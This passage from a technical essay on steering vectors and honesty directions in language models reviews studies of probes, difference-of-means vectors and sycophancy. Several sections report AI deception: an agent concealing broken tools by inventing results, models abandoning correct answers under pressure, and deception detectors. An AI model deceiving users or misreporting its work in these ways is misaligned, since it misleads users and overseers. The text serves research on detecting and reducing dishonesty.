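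A milder version appeared in a Qwen model that had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. As steering increased from negative to positive within a moderate range, truthful answers rose from 53% to 69% when the bit was 1 and fell from 19% to 11% when it was 0. Jayabahu points out that such results could reflect either a bias towards one answer or a change in the model's representation of the bit. Either way, the effect on answers is fairly consistent, while the effect on honesty reverses with the bit. If an experimenter scores a vector for the content of an answer as a vector for honesty, it will look anti-steerable on about half the inputs.

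### How far unevenness should shift belief

Since a single direction can easily produce uneven steering, observing unevenness should change few minds. Bayes' theorem puts a rough size on this. Suppose that uneven steering is 80% likely if the model has one honesty direction and 95% likely if it has several. These figures are illustrative, and no study has estimated them. The first is high because the unstated assumptions often fail, and the second is not 100% because several directions might happen to respond alike in a limited test. Starting from even odds, the probability of several directions becomes

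0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Observing uneven steering moves belief from 50% to 54%. Someone who thought uneven steering was 60% likely under a single honesty direction would reach 61%, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact likelihood assumed.

Ten independent findings of unevenness, each with the same probabilities, would take even odds to about 85%. But studies of steering share many methods, including the difference of means, a single strength for all inputs and multiple-choice questions. If those methods cause the unevenness, the tenth study would find it for the same reason as the first and add very little evidence.

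The same observation is much stronger evidence against uniformity. Suppose unevenness in log-odds had a 5% chance of appearing if equal pushes had equal effects, through measurement error for instance, and a 95% chance otherwise. A 50% prior probability of uniformity would then fall to 5%. These figures are also illustrative, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values. The same data can nearly settle whether steering is uniform while leaving the number of honesty directions almost as uncertain as before.

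### Whether honesty belongs to any part of a model

The argument so far depends on honesty corresponding to something inside the model that one or more directions could capture. Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions the general form of this assumption in his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. One of his examples is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. The program can pick the better of two moves, but this practical knowledge lies in the whole search process, not in any one part of it. Similarly, a model might reliably say what it believes, or reliably fail to, without any internal variable for honesty. Smith later wrote that he should have stated his argument more confidently.

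Dispositionalism, a familiar account of belief, supports the same conclusion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible situations. The MASK benchmark similarly infers a model's belief from its consistent answers to neutral questions. If belief is a pattern in what the whole model would do, honesty is a match between one statement and that pattern, and there is no reason to expect it at a particular layer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) instead proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief. It also argues that a model trained only to predict text might still track truth because doing so helps it predict well.

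In reply to Smith, a property of a whole system can still be reliably detected and effectively changed through one part of it. For example, refusing harmful requests is a disposition of the whole chat model, yet Billa found that a direction at the middle layer of a small Llama model separated the relevant cases almost perfectly and worked for steering. Decodability and use require only a correlation and a causal effect, not that honesty be located anywhere, so both could hold even if Smith is right about what honesty is.

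This reply shows that a useful honesty direction is possible, but not that one exists. Refusals resemble one another, whereas an honest answer about a poverty rate and an honest answer about a deleted file have little in common except their relation to what the model believes. Uneven steering doesn't help settle the question, since both sides can expect it. Equally effective steering across contexts wouldn't settle it either, because a single direction might control honesty very well even if honesty is a property of the whole model.

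The objection is a bigger problem for the labels. Every calculation above assumes that the experimenter knows which answer is honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need that can be confidently labeled as honest or deceptive, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. A wrong label reverses the sign of the measured effect. If steering adds exactly 2 to the log-odds of honesty on every input and 10% of the labels in a two-answer test are wrong, the measured average effect will be 1.6 and 10% of the inputs will appear anti-steerable. If a model's dispositions conflict, so that it has no settled belief about a question, neither label is correct for that input.

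## First explanation: one direction, poorly estimated

Steering could be uneven even if there is a single honesty direction, because the vector used to steer may be a poor estimate of it. On this explanation, a push along some direction d raises the log-odds of an honest answer by a similar amount in every context, but experimenters add the vector v = cd + r. The remainder r comes from too few examples, too narrow a range of examples, or a method that estimates something other than d. Since the cd part helps in every context, failures and reversals must come from r. If this explanation is right, better estimates of d should make steering more even across inputs as well as stronger on average.

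### Too few examples

Suppose that each pair of honest and dishonest examples gives an activation difference equal to the true difference δ plus random noise. Averaging n pairs leaves an error whose total variance is tr(Σ)/n, where tr(Σ) is the noise variance summed over every dimension of the activation. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the same rule for a case in which one of the two averages is fixed and the other comes from random examples. The usual measure of how well two vectors agree is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The estimated vector's cosine with the true one is roughly

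cos ≈ 1/√(1 + k/n), where k = tr(Σ)/‖δ‖²

If an activation has 4,000 numbers, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of a tenth of the length of δ, then k is 40, because thousands of small errors add up. Ten pairs give a cosine of 0.45, a hundred give 0.85 and a thousand give 0.98.

Noise also makes the estimated vector longer, which may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). As the number of contrasting examples grew, the raw difference between the two averages shrank, yet steering improved. With a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept working better as the strength increased. But the improvement was in how strongly the model expressed the trait on average, which doesn't show whether steering became more consistent across inputs.

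Braun measured the noise directly in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each of 36 datasets on personality and attitudes, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then recomputed it from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. On most datasets, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. The reference is also noisy, but correcting for that with the formula above lowers 0.95 only to about 0.93. A vector computed from 250 pairs is therefore close to the best that more pairs from the same dataset could give. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used 250 pairs and still found that 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way.

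The little sampling noise that remains is unlikely to have caused the reversals on a third of inputs. At a cosine of 0.95, r is about a third as long as the part along d. If r pointed in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, its effect on the answer would typically be only 1/64 of the effect of an equally long push in the most effective direction. It could then reverse the result only on inputs that barely respond to d. This estimate is rough because real noise is larger in some directions than in others.

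Braun's other measurement suggests a different cause. He compared each pair's activation difference with the steering vector, which is the average over all pairs. On the most steerable datasets the differences mostly pointed the same way, while on the least steerable ones they scattered, and some were perpendicular to the vector. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Averaging 250 pairs would remove most of the scatter from the vector if it were only noise, but if the pairs differ in what separates their two answers, the average can be very precise and still match few of them.

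### Narrow examples

More data of the same kind reduces noise but not bias. Suppose dataset i gives the vector d + bᵢ, where d is the true honesty direction and bᵢ reflects whatever else separates the dataset's honest examples from its dishonest ones, such as an expected answer that is always the true one. If d has length 1 and bᵢ has length 2 at right angles to it, the vector's cosine with d is 1/√5, or 0.45, however many examples the dataset has. Averaging the vectors from 41 such datasets with unrelated biases would raise the cosine to 0.95.

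Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found a similar pattern in detection. They trained probes on 41 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and tested them on eight others, which covered different tasks (sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation). In a LLaMA-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but 54% accurate on the eight datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the eight to 69%, and a difference-of-means probe reached 70%. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, as one would expect if the main problem was bias and not noise.

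The result was encouraging in 2024, but it supports a weaker claim than that the model has one honesty direction. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. The probe's input also combined selected attention heads from different layers into one long vector, so the probe did not find a direction at any single place in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues left steering to future work.

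Narrow training data may hurt steering less than detection. A detector trained on TruthfulQA was nearly useless on average across Liu and colleagues' eight test datasets, but *Steering When Necessary* reports that vectors learned from TruthfulQA helped on two of those datasets in the same LLaMA-2 model. Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method that shifts selected attention heads, raised the multiple-choice score from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA, and the method that *Steering When Necessary* proposes did better.

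### Whether broader data makes steering more even

A difference of means can also go wrong when the mix of tasks differs between the honest and dishonest examples. Suppose that 90 of 100 honest examples come from task A and 90 of 100 dishonest ones from task B. If a and b are the average activations for the two tasks, the pooled difference is the honesty difference plus 0.8(a − b), so steering along it also pushes the model towards task A. A type-balanced vector avoids this by subtracting dishonest from honest within each task and then averaging the results:

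v = average over tasks of (honest mean − dishonest mean)

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered with such a vector in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. They gave Qwen3-14B, working as an agent, five types of task that it could not properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The model could report the problem or hide it, for instance by inventing a result. A detector, which read the activations before the model had committed to either, flagged 264 of 500 runs. The researchers steered only those runs, adding the vector at every layer. Honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6% of all runs.

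Steering affected individual runs less evenly than that total suggests. Of the 216 flagged runs that had been deceptive without steering, 121 became honest, 88 stayed deceptive and 7 produced invalid output. Of the 48 that had been honest, 35 stayed honest and 13 became deceptive, so balancing the tasks did not eliminate reversals. The detector had mistaken these 48 runs for deceptive ones, so they are not typical honest runs, and steering may easily change a borderline run in either direction. The study doesn't compare the balanced vector with an unbalanced one or give steering results for each type of task, so it cannot show whether balancing made the effect more even.

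Changing the prompts does not seem to help much either. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, varying whether the prompt ended with the answer, included an instruction to show the trait, or included five worked examples. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but they steered about equally well on average, and datasets that steered badly with one type tended to steer badly with the others. If a tilt specific to one type of prompt caused the reversals, at least one of the seven types should have largely avoided them.

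Training on broader data has improved detection, but there is little evidence so far that it makes steering more even. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained jointly on different kinds of truth and found a general direction that detected truthfulness well but steered slightly backwards. The missing experiment would compute steering vectors from one dataset, from several and from dozens, then measure the slope for each vector on the same individual inputs.

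### The best detector and the best steering vector

The remaining possible source of error is how the direction is calculated. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* proves that, of all single vectors, the difference of means moves dishonest activations closest to their honest counterparts, measured by average squared distance. It may not be the best vector for changing what the model says.

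Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker tested the choice of method in November 2026, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Earlier studies had compared a probe with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker examined a continuous family of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Here v is the difference of means, Σ describes how much activations vary within each class (such as true answers or false ones), and I is the identity matrix. A small λ turns the direction away from features that vary a lot within a class. The result approximates the Fisher discriminant, the direction that separates two classes best relative to their spread, but does not match it exactly because there were fewer examples than dimensions. A large λ makes Σ irrelevant and leaves the difference of means.

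For the four two-number activations used earlier to introduce the difference of means, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). As λ approaches 0, this becomes (1, −1), the probe that separated honest from dishonest answers perfectly. At λ = 1 it is (2, −1), and as λ grows, the direction approaches (1, 0), the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 1 in this example.

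A fair comparison also requires that all directions disturb the model equally, since one could otherwise score higher merely by disturbing it more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small change in next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one, on TruthfulQA questions not used to compute the directions.

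In all three models, probes worked best near λ = τ, while steering worked best much closer to the difference of means:

| Model | AUROC of the best probe | Steering effect at λ = τ | Steering effect of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 21% | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.961 | 25% | 110% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.968 | 64% | 107% |

The steering effects are percentages of what the difference of means achieved. The researchers chose the best direction on one half of the test questions and measured its effect on the other half.

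Sentiment, tested on restaurant and business reviews, looked like an exception when the probe used a longer piece of each review than the steering prompt contained. In that setup, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. When the probe and the prompt used the same text, the direction at λ = τ fell to between 22% and 54% of the effect, and the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

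Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each of the three models for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the difference of means did not steer the model. The combinations are far from independent tests because they share three models and two datasets, but the pattern is very consistent.

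This shows that a badly chosen estimator can make a direction look weak. An experimenter who steered LLaMA with the best truthfulness probe would miss about four fifths of the effect. But poor estimation does little to explain the best-documented reversals, because Tan and colleagues and Braun already used the difference of means. There is some room for improvement at other layers. At layer 20 of Qwen, an intermediate direction moved the answer margin by 0.30, compared with 0.13 for the difference of means. These effects are averages over questions, however, so they do not show whether a better estimator would make anti-steerable inputs steerable.

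### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

In the two-number example, the second number contains no information about honesty by itself, but subtracting it in the probe (1, −1) cancels irrelevant variation such as answer length. Similarly, a parent can weigh a baby by stepping on a scale with the baby and subtracting their own weight, but losing weight won't make the baby heavier. Steering along (1, −1) is a similar mistake because part of the push changes answer length.

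In the real models, directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. For the same side effect, they allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference of means did. If behaviour responds only to the part of the push along the difference of means, the probe at λ = τ should affect truthfulness about a third as much as the difference of means does. That prediction is close for Qwen, too high for LLaMA and much too low for Gemma.

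A vector can also detect lies poorly and still steer. Gemma's difference-of-means vector for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, yet it moved the answer margin almost as much as Qwen's did. A vector's accuracy as a lie detector is therefore a poor test of how well it was estimated for steering.

### Confident and uncertain errors

The PopQA experiment in the same paper shows how a single vector can have very uneven effects for reasons that better estimation would not remove. PopQA is a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and films. The models answered each of 4,000 questions once in the ordinary way and five more times with random sampling, and could always reply "I don't know". An error is uncertain if the first answer came up again in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it came up again in at least four. Both categories include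 only questions for which none of the six answers was correct.

Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown", using the difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table gives the rise in "I don't know" replies, in percentage points:

| Questions | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
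| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text, so most of the rise on uncertain errors comes from the vector itself. But every direction, including the random one, moved uncertain errors more than confident ones at every strength, so that gap needs another explanation. A count of changed replies would show the gap even if the vector were perfect, because close calls change most easily, as in the earlier example of three equal pushes.

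Steering more strongly doesn't solve the problem. A strength that raised abstention on LLaMA's confident errors by 40 points also raised abstention on its correct answers by 33. Some of the confident errors may also be honest mistakes, which an honesty vector shouldn't change.

### Whether behaviour can identify one vector

All of this assumes that there is a correct vector to estimate. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that no amount of behavioural evidence could single one out. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately αJ(x)v, where the matrix J(x) records how each logit responds to each number in the activation on input x. The null space of J(x) is the set of directions that change no logit. If u is in it, then

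J(x)(v + u) = J(x)v + 0 = J(x)v

so v and v + u have the same effect. If the output depended on only the first two of three numbers, for example, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would steer identically.

The algebra is correct for one input, but steering uses the same vector on many. To be invisible on all of them, u must lie in every input's null space. If only the third number has no effect on one input's logits, and only the second has no effect on another's, then no direction is invisible on both, and comparing the two inputs identifies the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume, without measuring it, that prompts share a null space. In these models, J(x) has more rows (logits) than columns (activation dimensions), so it need not have a nonzero null space.

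The paper estimates how many directions have no effect on the output from how activations vary. Across 200 prompts, activations varied noticeably in 57 to 63 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and the paper treats the remaining directions as having no effect. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 independent directions around their average, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would show no variation, however the model used them. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a strong effect. The paper acknowledges that it has not verified that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output.

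The main experiment added random perpendicular perturbations of length 1 to v, and classifiers scored the resulting text almost the same. The vector v was an unnormalized difference of means, and the paper does not report its length. If v had length 10, the perturbed vector would have a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so similar behaviour would be no surprise.

An appendix uses perturbations as long as v, and these had clear effects. In Qwen, steering with the truthfulness vector moved the logits a distance of 113, and adding the perturbation moved them another 118. Across all traits and both models, the perturbation moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as the vector itself had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further still. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times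 as long as adding one. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, adding the perturbation would therefore move the logits 1/√2, or 0.71, times as far as replacing v. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so the perturbations had less effect there than this simple account predicts.

It is also unclear how strongly the compared vectors steered. The paper calls two vectors equivalent when the text they produce gets similar scores for the trait, so two vectors that both do nothing would pass. It says that steering reliably shifted behaviour, but has no table comparing trait scores with and without steering. One pair of sentiment vectors in Llama had a cosine of −0.54 and still counted as equivalent. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in different directions if both have strong effects, so weak steering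 explains this result at least as well as a large null space does.

One of the paper's own tests suggests the opposite for truthfulness, the trait closest to honesty. On prompts like those used to build the vector, the original and perturbed versions differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, well above the paper's threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. The paper attributes this to the classifier's higher variance, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would normally make the difference smaller.

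Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence that quite different vectors can steer a model in the same way, because they checked that theirs steered. They mapped the sentiment vectors of LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma, using linear maps between the models' activations fitted on neutral text. The mapped vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own sentiment vector, but produced about 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's vector apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. A low cosine between two honesty vectors is therefore weak evidence that either one is badly estimated, or that the model has two honesty directions.

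## Second explanation: separate truth directions for separate contexts

A model could have several honesty directions, although a low cosine between two honesty vectors is only weak evidence that it does. It might separate honest from dishonest answers along one direction when it recalls facts, and along another when a user presses it to agree. A vector computed from factual questions would then correct factual lies but not reduce sycophancy. The effect of steering would differ between contexts, and more data from the original context would not remove the difference.

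### What counts as a separate direction

A direction belongs to a separate mechanism if steering along it works in its own context, does little in others, and still works after the experimenter removes whatever the contexts share. The removal matters because a vector that contains the shared direction can still seem specific to one context if the model is easier to steer there.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compared flattery, genuine agreement with a user's true claim, and sycophantic agreement with a false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model knows the answer. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. Different directions can still have the same effects, so the researchers also steered the model. Steering along the direction for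 sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

That selectivity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unsteered model already agreed with the true claims and with almost none of the false ones. A vector for agreement in general would also have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its ceiling. The removal test is more informative. The researchers removed the subspaces for genuine agreement and flattery from the vector, and what remained still steered sycophantic agreement selectively. A general agreement vector would probably have lost much of its effect.

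Steering that works in only one context can also come from one representation that later layers read differently. Suppose that the gain along a single honesty direction is high for factual questions (context A) and close to zero when a user pushes back (context B). A vector from A will fail in B, just as it would if B had a direction of its own. Two other measurements separate the cases:

| Measurement | Separate representations | One representation, read differently |
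|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted in A, tested in B | Fails | Works |
| Vector from A, used to steer in B | Fails | Fails |
| Vector from B, used to steer in B | Works | Fails |

The table assumes well-estimated directions, since narrow training data can also make a probe fail in B.

### Correct answers on different tasks

Much of the evidence for several directions comes from studies of correctness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly on seven tasks, including trivia, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic. In Qwen-2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on other tasks than on their own. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions, were an exception. They had a cosine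 similarity above 0.7 and transferred well.

A probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh. The best weighted combination of the six separate probes did not work well either, so the seventh task's direction lay at least partly outside the span of the other six. A more flexible classifier, which routed each activation among 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same tasks.

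Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable", but their results suggest a milder conclusion. A single probe trained on all seven tasks performed only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones, so one direction can capture most of what the specialised probes detect when the training data cover every task. Directions with a cosine just below 0.5 are also far from perpendicular. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02.

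The researchers also fitted sparse probes, which use as few of the activation's numbers as possible. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. This is weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate information, because when several numbers carry the same signal, a sparse method may keep any one of them. Two tasks could therefore depend on the same signal and still produce probes that use different numbers.

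In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) also found low cosines. They computed directions from the difference between right and wrong answers on school science questions (the ARC-Challenge benchmark), biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, using about fifty questions for each. Across five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and most were below 0.17. But the science direction also worked well on biology. In the smallest Qwen model, using it to choose biology answers gave the right one 20 percentage points more often than using the model's own probabilities, although the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16.

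Noise may account for part of this. The variation reported in the paper suggests that two directions computed from separate sets of fifty science questions would have a cosine of only about 0.6 in that Qwen model and 0.4 in the smallest Llama. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. They group the science and biology questions together as factual correctness, and treat the plausibility of a sentence's ending and the truthfulness that TruthfulQA tests as two other kinds. In three models, the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points over the model's own probabilities, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45.

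Both studies concern whether answers are correct, not whether the model is honest, so they count honest mistakes as errors. Models make mistakes for different reasons. A model may get a sum wrong because it slipped in the calculation, or a date wrong because it never learned it. The signs of an impending error could therefore differ between tasks even if the model represented lying the same way in every context.

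### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, published in February 2026, offers a way to reconcile successful and failed transfer. It holds that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in only one, and many in between. The study that proposed it tested probes, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, on five types of truth:

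| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

For the first four types, the researchers wrote the statement as the model's reply to a request for a fact. The model did not choose what to say, so these examples test truth.

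They also tested two kinds of lie, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions to find out its own answers. They then repeated the questions with an invented biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured one option. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's. In the matching honest example, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. Llama-70B switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. Expectation-inverted lies use scenarios that reverse the usual link between telling the truth and doing what the context calls for, so a probe for literal truth and a probe for honesty should give different results.

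Probes transferred well between most types of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But probes transferred poorly to sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55, and to expectation-inverted lies. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with a probe trained on sycophantic lies scoring 0.60 on definitions. A probe trained on all the domains together did almost as well as the best specialised probe in each. Training on 41 datasets had similarly helped Liu and colleagues.

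The contrast between truth and lies may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose the layer and the type of probe based on how well probes transferred among the types of truth, without considering sycophancy. The layer matters because how widely a truth direction generalizes varies with depth and task difficulty, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found.

### A better measure of similarity

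The ordinary cosine treats every dimension of an activation alike, although activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In the spectrum study, the data effectively varied in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The probes w₁ = (1, 2) and w₂ = (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which makes them look opposed. But if the first number in the activations has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (9 − 0.04)/(9 + 0.04), or about 0.99. The probes differ only in the weight they give the second number, which barely changes, so they rank activations in almost the same order.

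Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The low cosines in the studies of correctness are therefore weak evidence for separate directions by themselves. The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured directly is stronger evidence.

The near-perfect fit is partly expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a domain's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, any other probe whose scores correlate with that probe's scores will do well there too. The measure shows that the sycophancy probe and the others respond to different variation in the activations, but not why.

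### Removing the shared directions first

To find general and specific directions in the same model, the researchers removed directions in two stages. The first stage looks for whatever the domains share:

1. Train one probe on all the domains together, and scale its direction w to length 1.
2. Delete that direction from every activation by replacing h with h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its direction, and repeat. Five rounds give the five perpendicular general directions described earlier.
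4. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.

In the second stage, they trained probes on each domain separately, using the activations left over. Most of the resulting directions performed well in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

The procedure partly explains why the leftover directions failed in other domains, since the first stage should already have removed any direction that worked everywhere. The leftover activations still separated true from false within a domain, which is more informative because it shows that the general directions do not capture all of the distinction.

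In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, such as fictional truth, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still worked perfectly in their own domains. Some of their transfer to other domains survived and some collapsed, depending on which type the researchers had erased. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results, it gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains. Most of the structure therefore seems to lie between a single truth direction and a separate direction for each context.

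Since a model need not use every direction that a probe can read, the case for separate mechanisms depends on steering.

### Steering with general and specific directions

The spectrum study's steering experiment used Llama-8B and the 1,024 factual questions mentioned earlier. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. The researchers added a direction to the output of one component at layer 15, always at the same strength, and measured the change in

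log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The average change was +0.05 for the 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the single general one. Most of the specific directions helped, but the one for sycophancy did more harm than the general direction. Those that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both the right and wrong answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

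An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05, and a decrease of 0.07 multiplies them by about 0.93. Even on the questions where the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.

The test also favoured the specific directions, because every question was factual and many of those directions came from datasets of factual statements, while the general direction had to fit sycophantic lies as well. The researchers suggest that this is why the general direction failed. A fairer test would also steer in the other contexts, to see whether the sycophancy direction reduces sycophancy and whether the factual directions fail there. Without that test, the experiment cannot show that each direction works only in its own context.

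In one respect, the results count against separate mechanisms. A direction from statements about chemical elements was supposed to work as a probe only in that domain, yet it was among the directions that helped when used for steering on test questions about all sorts of facts.

The general direction may also have failed because of how the researchers computed it. They trained it as a classifier, and in Sadeghi and Becker's tests the best classifiers of truth steered much worse than a difference of means. The specific directions came from the same kind of procedure, so the training method cannot fully explain why they steered differently from the general one, but a general direction computed as a difference of means might still steer well. The honesty vector reduced lying in MASK, Among Us and AuditBench, which suggests that a single vector can work in quite different contexts.

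In the study's other explanation, a general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. A probe along the sum would work in every context, but a push along it would be spread over many directions that the current question does not use. If a push of length 1 is divided equally among 14 perpendicular directions, each receives 1/√14, or about 0.27. This would make general steering weak, but it would backfire only if some of the directions in the sum favoured the wrong answer, as the sycophancy direction did here.

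### Accurate answers and steadfast answers

Two vectors, one that changed only factual truth and one that changed only sycophancy, would be stronger evidence that the two are separate. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report such a dissociation in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked small models questions from TruthfulQA, replied with a mild challenge such as "are you sure?", and counted how often a correct first answer became an incorrect second one. They steered the models by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads.

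In Gemma-3-4B, steering along the truth direction from *Inference-Time Intervention* made first and second answers more accurate, but hardly changed how often correct answers flipped. Steering against a sycophancy direction reduced flips from 40.7% to 34.4% of initially correct answers in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The two directions are not entirely separate, because the weights for truth and sycophancy had an average cosine of −0.22 in Gemma's attention heads. The sycophancy direction points towards giving in, so the negative cosine means that moving towards truth also moves the model slightly away from giving in.

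The comparison with the truth direction used Gemma, where the counts are small. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the reported percentages, steering against sycophancy reduced flips from 35 among 86 correct first answers to 31 among 90. Wrong first answers that the model corrected when challenged rose from 19 to 29. The vector would then have improved accuracy at least as much as it prevented flips, so the dissociation is not clean. The Llama result is clearer. By the same calculation, flips fell from 44 to 21, while corrections barely changed, from 20 to 18. But random vectors in the same heads also reduced Llama's flip rate, to 42.7%, so disruption probably caused some of that fall.

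Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, disputes that truth and sycophancy have distinct mechanisms. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between true and false claims made by a user, and between true and false statements with no user involved. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the most responsive heads were the same in both cases. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging separate statements went from 69% to 70%.

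One head can write different information along different directions, so two contexts can share heads without sharing a direction. Pandey found that many of the heads that respond to factual correctness also responded when users expressed opinions on contested questions with no factual answer, but along an almost perpendicular direction. The directions for false claims by users and false statements in general were much closer, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 in individual heads. Probes trained on users' false claims also detected false statements in general fairly well in three models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85, but the AUROC was only 0.61 in a small Qwen model.

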